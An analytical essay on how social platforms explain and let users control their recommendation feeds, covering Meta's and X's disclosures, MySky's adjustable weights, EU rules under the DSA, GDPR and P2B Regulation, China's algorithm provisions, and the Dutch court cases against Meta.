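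Meta gives a much longer general account. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), it promised to be more open about several of its ranking systems and to give experts additional detail. Its page on the ordering of posts from friends and followed pages now sorts the prediction models into groups by influence. Each group is listed alphabetically, so readers can see that predicted sharing is in the top group and predicted "worth your time" answers are in a lower one, but not how much either counts. Meta adds that a prediction's influence varies with the person and the post. Watching time may matter more for a video and a click more for an article, and some people never press "Like". If so, no single list of weights would describe everyone's feed, which is a fair objection to asking for one.

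The top group also includes a prediction that few users would guess. Facebook estimates how likely the user's reaction to a page's post is to encourage the page's owner to share more posts that the user would value. A post can therefore rank higher partly because a "like" from this user is likely to encourage its author to post more. Meta presents this as a benefit to the user, and it may be one, but it also keeps the platform supplied with posts. A label such as "you often watch videos from this page" wouldn't reveal this prediction.

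### What X published and what it kept

In March 2023, Twitter (now X) went further than any other large platform by publishing much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The accompanying notes listed the weights the software used in early April 2023 to combine its predictions about each post, including 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report of the post.

Each weight multiplies a probability. Suppose that the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post, a 1% chance that she will reply to it and a 0.1% chance that she will report it:

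0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 − 369 × 0.001 = 0.05 + 0.135 − 0.369 = −0.184

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report outweighs both of the others. Outsiders could learn a good deal about the platform's priorities from these figures, for instance that it valued a reply 27 times as highly as a like. Disclosing weights creates the most direct conflict between openness about priorities and the risk of gaming, because people who wanted attention could use the same figures to write posts that provoke replies.

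Twitter left the models' learned numbers and training data out of the release, citing users' privacy and safety. It also left out the code for ads and any code it thought would help people abuse the platform. Without the models, outsiders could not calculate the 10% or the 0.1% for a real post, so they could not check why a particular user had seen it. They also could not confirm that Twitter was running the published program.

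Even so, within hours of publication, readers found that the software recorded whether a post's author was Elon Musk, the company's owner, and whether the author was a Democrat or a Republican. A label beside a post would not have revealed this. Twitter's engineers said they used these tags only to measure the effects of changes, and they then removed the tags.

X published a new version in January 2026, built around a transformer that predicts what the user will do with each post. The score was still a weighted sum of predicted actions, but X left out the values of the weights. The release was therefore less informative than the 2023 one about what X wanted from its users.

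### From reasons to controls

Platforms have lately put more effort into letting users change their recommendations than into explaining them. Meta introduced one such feature, "Your Algorithm", for Instagram's short videos in December 2025, extended it to more of Instagram in June 2026 and announced it for Facebook in October (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

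On Facebook, users can see a list of topics that the system has inferred they like, and add or remove some. They can also type what they want into a chatbot prompt. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook may ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post as interesting or not, and that the company promises to update recommendations in real time.

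The list of topics is a kind of explanation, and in one respect it is better than a label on a post, because a user who finds "wedding planning" on her list six months after the wedding learns something true about the system and can correct it at once. The list doesn't show her how much the topic counts, however. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for advertisers by a company that sells social media software, points out that Meta's announcement contains no public formula for weighing stated preferences. A later engineering post partly explained the weighting. According to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), Facebook gives a newly added topic extra weight for a limited period.

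An instruction to a recommender can lose its effect even when the user meant it to last. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines a person who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps returning to the illness. Meta combines users' instructions with the signals it already had, so if she removes the topic and then watches one more video about it out of worry, she may not know which will affect her feed more. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, thinks a pause should last for its stated time whatever the user reads in the meantime. He also wants platforms to distinguish between showing less of a topic, pausing it and excluding it. TikTok says its topic settings don't remove a subject entirely.

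Users can't tell whether a control works by looking at their own feed, because they don't know what they would have seen without it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons in 2022 with data from more than 22,000 volunteers, and compared people whose clicks reached YouTube with people whose clicks did not. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations similar to the rejected video, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Facebook's controls use newer technology than YouTube's did then, but the same comparison would work just as well on them.

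### A feed with its settings on show

Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built MySky on the opposite principle. It is a feed for Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders supply feeds. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), MySky's makers argue that the composition of a person's information environment "should not be a platform secret". They report more than 60,000 daily users.

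The settings panel follows the order of the software's stages. At the top, the user chooses where the software gets posts for the feed. In one screenshot, 30% come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. The ranking weights come next, including one for engagement, meaning how likely the user is to like, share or comment on a post, and one for how constructive the post is. At the end, the software penalises repeated authors and topics.

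Suppose MySky adds up the two scores by weight. One post scores 0.9 for engaging and 0.2 for constructive, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. With weights of 0.5 each, the second post ranks first, by 0.60 to 0.55. If the user raises the weight on engagement above about 0.56, the first post ranks higher. She can run this experiment herself, whereas on Facebook or TikTok only the company can. For users patient enough to try it, moving a slider also explains why they are seeing a post better than most written explanations do.

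The panel shows both the weights and the goals, since "engaging" and "constructive" name what the feed is designed to promote. It shows less about the scores that the weights multiply. A user can see that constructiveness counts for half and still disagree with which posts the software rates as constructive. To check those ratings, she would need to know how the model scores posts, which a slider can't show.

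MySky is weak evidence that Facebook could do the same. A feed with 60,000 daily users is hardly worth a spammer's time, and its makers are researchers who want others to adopt their approach, so copying doesn't threaten them. The panel also contains nothing like the shop's margin, because the feed doesn't sell stock. However, the design may make gaming harder even with many more users. When users set different weights, a spammer has no single formula to write for, and a deliberately provocative post would do well only with people who had asked for engagement.

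Most people will probably never move a slider. DiResta and Kramer acknowledge that default settings are powerful and that no algorithm is free of values. MySky's makers chose its defaults, just as Meta chose Facebook's. A MySky user who keeps the defaults gets a feed designed by somebody else, but she can open the panel and read what they chose.

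## What the law makes platforms explain, and the limits set by trade secrets

MySky's makers chose to open their settings to users. Companies that don't want to do this have to disclose only what the law requires. In the European Union, platforms must describe in general terms how they rank content and give a reason for each advertisement, and companies that let software make serious decisions about people must explain those decisions on request. But users have no general right to be told why they saw a particular post.

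### A general account in the terms

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms, meaning services that store and spread what other people supply, such as social networks, video sites and marketplaces. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call it the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of recommender systems. Article 27, in the text that the Council of the EU published, requires a platform to set out in its terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language:

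- the main parameters of its recommender systems
- the criteria that matter most in determining what it suggests
- the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters
- any options users have to change or influence them

If the platform offers several ways of ordering its content, users must also be able to choose one and change it at any time. The control must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the site or app where the ranking appears.

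Suppose Ana's film shop becomes a marketplace for other sellers and keeps ranking films by 0.9 × predicted interest + 0.1 × margin. Its terms could say, "We put the films we expect you to enjoy first, because satisfied customers come back. We also consider our margin, which pays for the service." This names the criteria and gives reasons for their importance without revealing the weights. Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* points out that platforms need not list every parameter. Article 27 doesn't cover search engines.

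The shop might try to leave the margin out, arguing that a weight of 0.1 isn't among the most significant. But margin scores differ by up to four points, which changes the result of the formula by up to 0.4, so the margin can decide the order of any two films whose predicted ratings are within 0.44 stars of each other. That could include most pairs of films near the top of a list, where predictions are close together. The Act doesn't specify whether significance depends on a criterion's weight or on how often it changes the order.

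Article 27 also requires the parameters to explain why the platform suggests certain information to the user. Everybody gets the same terms, so the explanation is global, although the wording sounds like a promise of individual reasons. Ana would learn that the margin affects the ranking, but not that it put F above D this evening.

The rules for advertisements are stricter and require a local explanation of each ad. Under Article 26, a platform must show each person that an ad is an ad, who is behind it and who paid for it. It must also give meaningful information, directly accessible from the ad, about the main parameters that determined who would see it and how to change them. Facebook's older ad explanations, which named one of several attributes and never mentioned exclusions, would be hard to reconcile with this wording. It is less clear whether a platform must also mention the advertiser's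 bid.

If Ana's shop sold only its own stock, none of this would apply to its film rankings, because it wouldn't be spreading other people's offers. A streaming service that makes or licenses everything it shows is probably in the same position. The "Because you watched X" row therefore largely isn't covered by the law most often cited on recommenders.

### A feed without the user's profile

Article 38 adds a duty for very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. For each recommender system, they must provide at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests or behaviour. A feed of the newest posts or a list of bestsellers would qualify as such an option.

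This option gives no written explanation, but it lets a user run a rough version of the deletion test. If she switches profiling off and the page hardly changes, her data mattered little. If the page changes completely, her data mattered, but she can't tell which part of it did because the switch removes her whole history at once.

In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court rejected Amazon's request to annul its designation as a very large platform, or at least to free it from Article 38 and from the duty to publish a searchable archive of ads. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. Amazon argued that this would make it harder for customers to find products that interest them, and would force it to promote well-known companies over small ones, because profiling helps to sell niche products. The court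 replied that customers can go back to the profiled version if they dislike the other one, that large companies can make niche products too, and that Amazon hadn't explained why a search by criteria couldn't find them.

The judges accepted that Article 38 restricts Amazon's freedom of commercial expression, but found the restriction justified because Amazon may still offer recommendations based on profiling and may present products as it likes in the option without profiling.

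I think the first reply is sound as long as switching is easy in both directions. Customers lose something if they can't find how to switch back, but the same is true if they can't find how to leave.

Both sides have appealed the judgment. MLex's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* reports Amazon's appeal, and MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports the Commission's, although the Commission had won. The Commission argues that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge some of these provisions in the way it did.

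### When a person can demand an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, comes closer to giving people a right to individual reasons. Under Article 15, people can ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right depends on Article 22, which covers decisions made by software alone that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

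A film recommendation meets the first condition but nearly always fails the second, because a poor suggestion doesn't affect someone as seriously as being refused a loan. The EU's data protection authorities took a similar view of most targeted advertising in guidelines adopted in 2018, with exceptions such as ads that exploit a person's known vulnerabilities. A job site that never shows a woman a senior post she is suited to seems more likely to meet the second condition. But someone would have to notice that the post was missing and then persuade a court that not seeing it affected her significantly.

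The first condition can be met even when another company makes the final decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer. By the same reasoning, a site's ranking of job applicants might count as an automated decision if employers relied on it heavily, even though people do the hiring.

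Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which leaves some room to argue that it reaches further. Either way, users of any recommender can ask for a copy of their personal data. Ana would get her ratings, and perhaps what the shop inferred from them, but not the reason she saw F.

### A refused phone contract

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged, by automated assessment, that she couldn't afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency had already said, among other things, that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy excused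 it from saying more.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK went back to court, where the judges noticed that the information she had received showed her to have very good credit, while the actual profiling had classed her as not creditworthy. They wondered what the right was worth if a company could supply incorrect information and nobody could check it.

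Their expert proposed that CK should get at least the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency should also list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the EU, by contrast, confirmed a genuine right to an explanation, which must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its purpose is to let the person contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

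The judges suggested that, for a profile like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that the search methods for recommenders produce. CK might learn, for example, that the agency would have passed her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

This kind of answer also protects most of the formula. If the score is a weighted sum, each counterfactual reveals only one equation about the weights, so a rival would need many of them to reconstruct the formula. But CK can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is true, so the problem the Vienna judges had noticed remains.

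### Who weighs the secret

EU law defines a trade secret by three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible in the trade, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 in Ana's shop might qualify, but the fact that the shop considers its profit is unlikely to.

In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that claims secrecy must hand the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's right and decides how much she gets to see. The judges also ruled out blanket exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which as a rule denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The data protection regulation already included a warning that trade secrets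 should not lead to a refusal of all information.

The procedure also gives CK an indirect check on whether her explanation is true, because an official who has seen the formula can compare it with the sentence she received. The procedure does the company little harm, since the regulation binds the authorities' staff to professional secrecy, but it is slow. CK's dispute produced a court decision in 2019, and in 2025 she was still waiting for the logic behind a €10 contract.

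The Digital Services Act uses outside inspectors in the same way for very large platforms.

| Who looks inside | What the platform must provide | How the Act protects secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Data needed to check compliance and, on request, an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms | They must take due account of trade secrets |
| Independent auditors, every year | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | They keep what they learn confidential, and published reports can omit it |
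| Approved researchers | Data for studying risks to society | They must show that they can keep data secure, and the platform can ask for changes to the request |

A platform that objects to a researcher's request on grounds of secrecy must do so within 15 days and propose an alternative way of providing suitable data. The national regulator then decides within another 15 days.

Amazon complained to the EU General Court that this access had no limits and would extend to confidential data. The judges pointed to these safeguards in response. They also rejected the complaint that the public archive of ads would let competitors copy an advertiser's strategy. They noted that anyone can already see an ad's content, and that Amazon hadn't shown that rivals couldn't infer the ad's targeting from the product and the page.

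Inspectors like these could find patterns that users can't see from the reasons they are each given. For example, the job site's login rule hid a senior post from more women than men. Researchers must also promise to publish their results free of charge, so the public can learn about such patterns without seeing the formula.

### What platforms owe their sellers

Sellers have had their own rights under the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation since July 2020. Article 5 requires marketplaces to state in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines must publish a similar description for businesses with websites. The description must let sellers understand whether and how far the ranking considers the characteristics of their goods and the relevance of those characteristics to consumers.

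Under Article 5, if sellers can influence their ranking by paying the platform, directly or indirectly, the platform must also describe how they can do this and what effect it has. Ana's shop, as a marketplace, would have to tell the seller of D that a higher commission raises a film's margin score and therefore its rank. It wouldn't have to tell Ana this beside the film. Article 7 also requires a platform to describe any differences between how it treats its own goods and those of other sellers.

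The regulation explicitly exempts platforms from disclosing their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. The second exemption reflects the argument about gaming, but "reasonable certainty" is a fairly high bar. Under the preamble, a platform's commercial interests should never lead it to refuse to disclose the main parameters, which also limits the argument about copying.

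The regulation is still in force, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Letslaw's *Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the reason is that newer laws have taken over part of its function. Some provisions that other laws refer to would remain temporarily. BILL, a legislation tracker, lists the proposal as being in trilogues, the negotiations between the Commission, Parliament and member states, with a latest date of 7 October 2026.

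Repealing the EU's Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation would cause problems for other laws that refer to it. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies, relies on the regulation to define services such as search engines. Sellers could also lose explanations of how rankings work, because Article 27 of the Digital Services Act doesn't specifically require platforms to describe paid influence on ranking and doesn't cover search engines.

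### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services took effect on 1 March 2022, after the EU's rules for sellers but before the duties in the Digital Services Act. Some of the Chinese provisions closely resemble the EU's.

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| General account | Main parameters and reasons for their importance, in the terms | Basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms, in an appropriate form |
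| Avoiding personalisation | An option without profiling, on very large platforms | An option not based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to turn recommendations off |
| Individual explanation | For automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Where an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests |
| Disclosure to the state | On request | Registration of the algorithm, with a self-assessment, for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
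| Trade secrets | Authorities weigh them against the right to information | Officials must keep confidential any they learn |
| Highest fine | 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) under the provisions themselves |

China's rules go further in requiring providers to let users choose or delete the tags that describe their personal characteristics, much as Meta now lets users edit a list of topics. The rules also prohibit using an algorithm to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits.

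The two systems differ most in the purpose of disclosure. China's provisions require companies to promote officially approved values in what they recommend, and registration shows the state which algorithms could shape opinion. In August 2022 the internet regulator published short descriptions of the first 30 registered algorithms. These gave the public some information, though a paragraph on how an app recommends videos is no more informative than a platform's terms. The regulator's power to suspend a service's updates is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine of 100,000 yuan, which would be trivial to a large company.

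### The first court orders

The first ruling on Articles 27 and 38 came from a private lawsuit. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a national election. As *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the complaint, Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever the user reopened them or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached both articles. The court reasoned that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue", and that nobody deliberately undoes a choice by moving between sections.

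The court ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice and to make the option directly accessible on the pages where it was missing or hidden. Meta argued that the order should lapse after the election and that it needed at least six to twelve months to comply. If both arguments had been accepted, Meta would not have had to change anything. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling, although about 4% of users had to wait longer.

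In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal left the orders in place and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance at €100,000 a day. The court disagreed with Bits of Freedom about the small "v" beside Instagram's "For You" label, which it considered a sufficiently familiar sign for a menu. It did not rule on the complaint that the unprofiled feed lacks essential functions, because the group had attached no claim to it.

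The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not need to re-examine whether Meta had violated the Act, because Meta had withdrawn its objections on that point, reserving them for full proceedings. The court wrote of "(alleged)" unlawful conduct. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a joint statement by four campaign organisations, therefore somewhat overstates the judgment by presenting it as confirming a violation. Meta told Reuters that it is "confident in our compliance". It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

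Meta changed its apps only in the Netherlands. Ireland matters more for the rest of the EU, because Meta's European company is based there. In April 2025 the four organisations behind the joint statement complained to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (5 May 2026), the regulator said it would examine whether users can directly and easily choose their recommender, and whether the design of either service manipulates them away from the option without profiling. It can fine a platform up to 6% of turnover. According to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over 'dark patterns'*, Meta denies any breach and says it announced the option without profiling in 2023.

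The European Commission's recent cases against recommenders concern harm rather than explanation, so a platform could describe a harmful feed accurately and still break the rules at issue. On 6 November 2026 the Commission published its preliminary view that TikTok's feed breaks the Act because it can lead people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* deals with how TikTok assessed and reduced that risk, not with how well it explains the feed. The same is true of the Commission's July findings on the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram.

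### What the duties achieve

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, saw "some progress" in Article 27 when the Act was new and details of how platforms recommend content were still scarce. Fabbri finds the duties on recommenders largely vague, and the Commission hasn't issued official guidance on what counts as an easily accessible control. Meta has used this gap in its defence, arguing that the Commission and European regulators should settle the question, not national courts. This argument is legally weak because the Act allows private lawsuits, but a company operating in 27 countries has a reasonable interest in a single answer.

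The Dutch and Irish cases concern the switch rather than the explanation, probably because the switch is easier for a judge to check. A judge can open Instagram, choose the unprofiled feed, close the app, reopen it and see whether the choice was saved. To decide whether the terms name the criteria that matter most, the judge would need access that only regulators, auditors and researchers have. Lawsuits by users are therefore a poor way to enforce the duty to explain, and a platform whose terms are vague but readable runs little risk of being sued.

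Bits of Freedom went beyond convenience and argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why. A lasting choice of feed helps people know which posts they are seeing, but to learn why, a Dutch user still has to read the platform's terms. That is very different from the explanations researchers have tested, which appear beside the recommended item.

Nobody yet knows how many people will switch to a recommender that doesn't use profiling. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids from outside experts to model how people interact with recommenders, including how often they make this switch.
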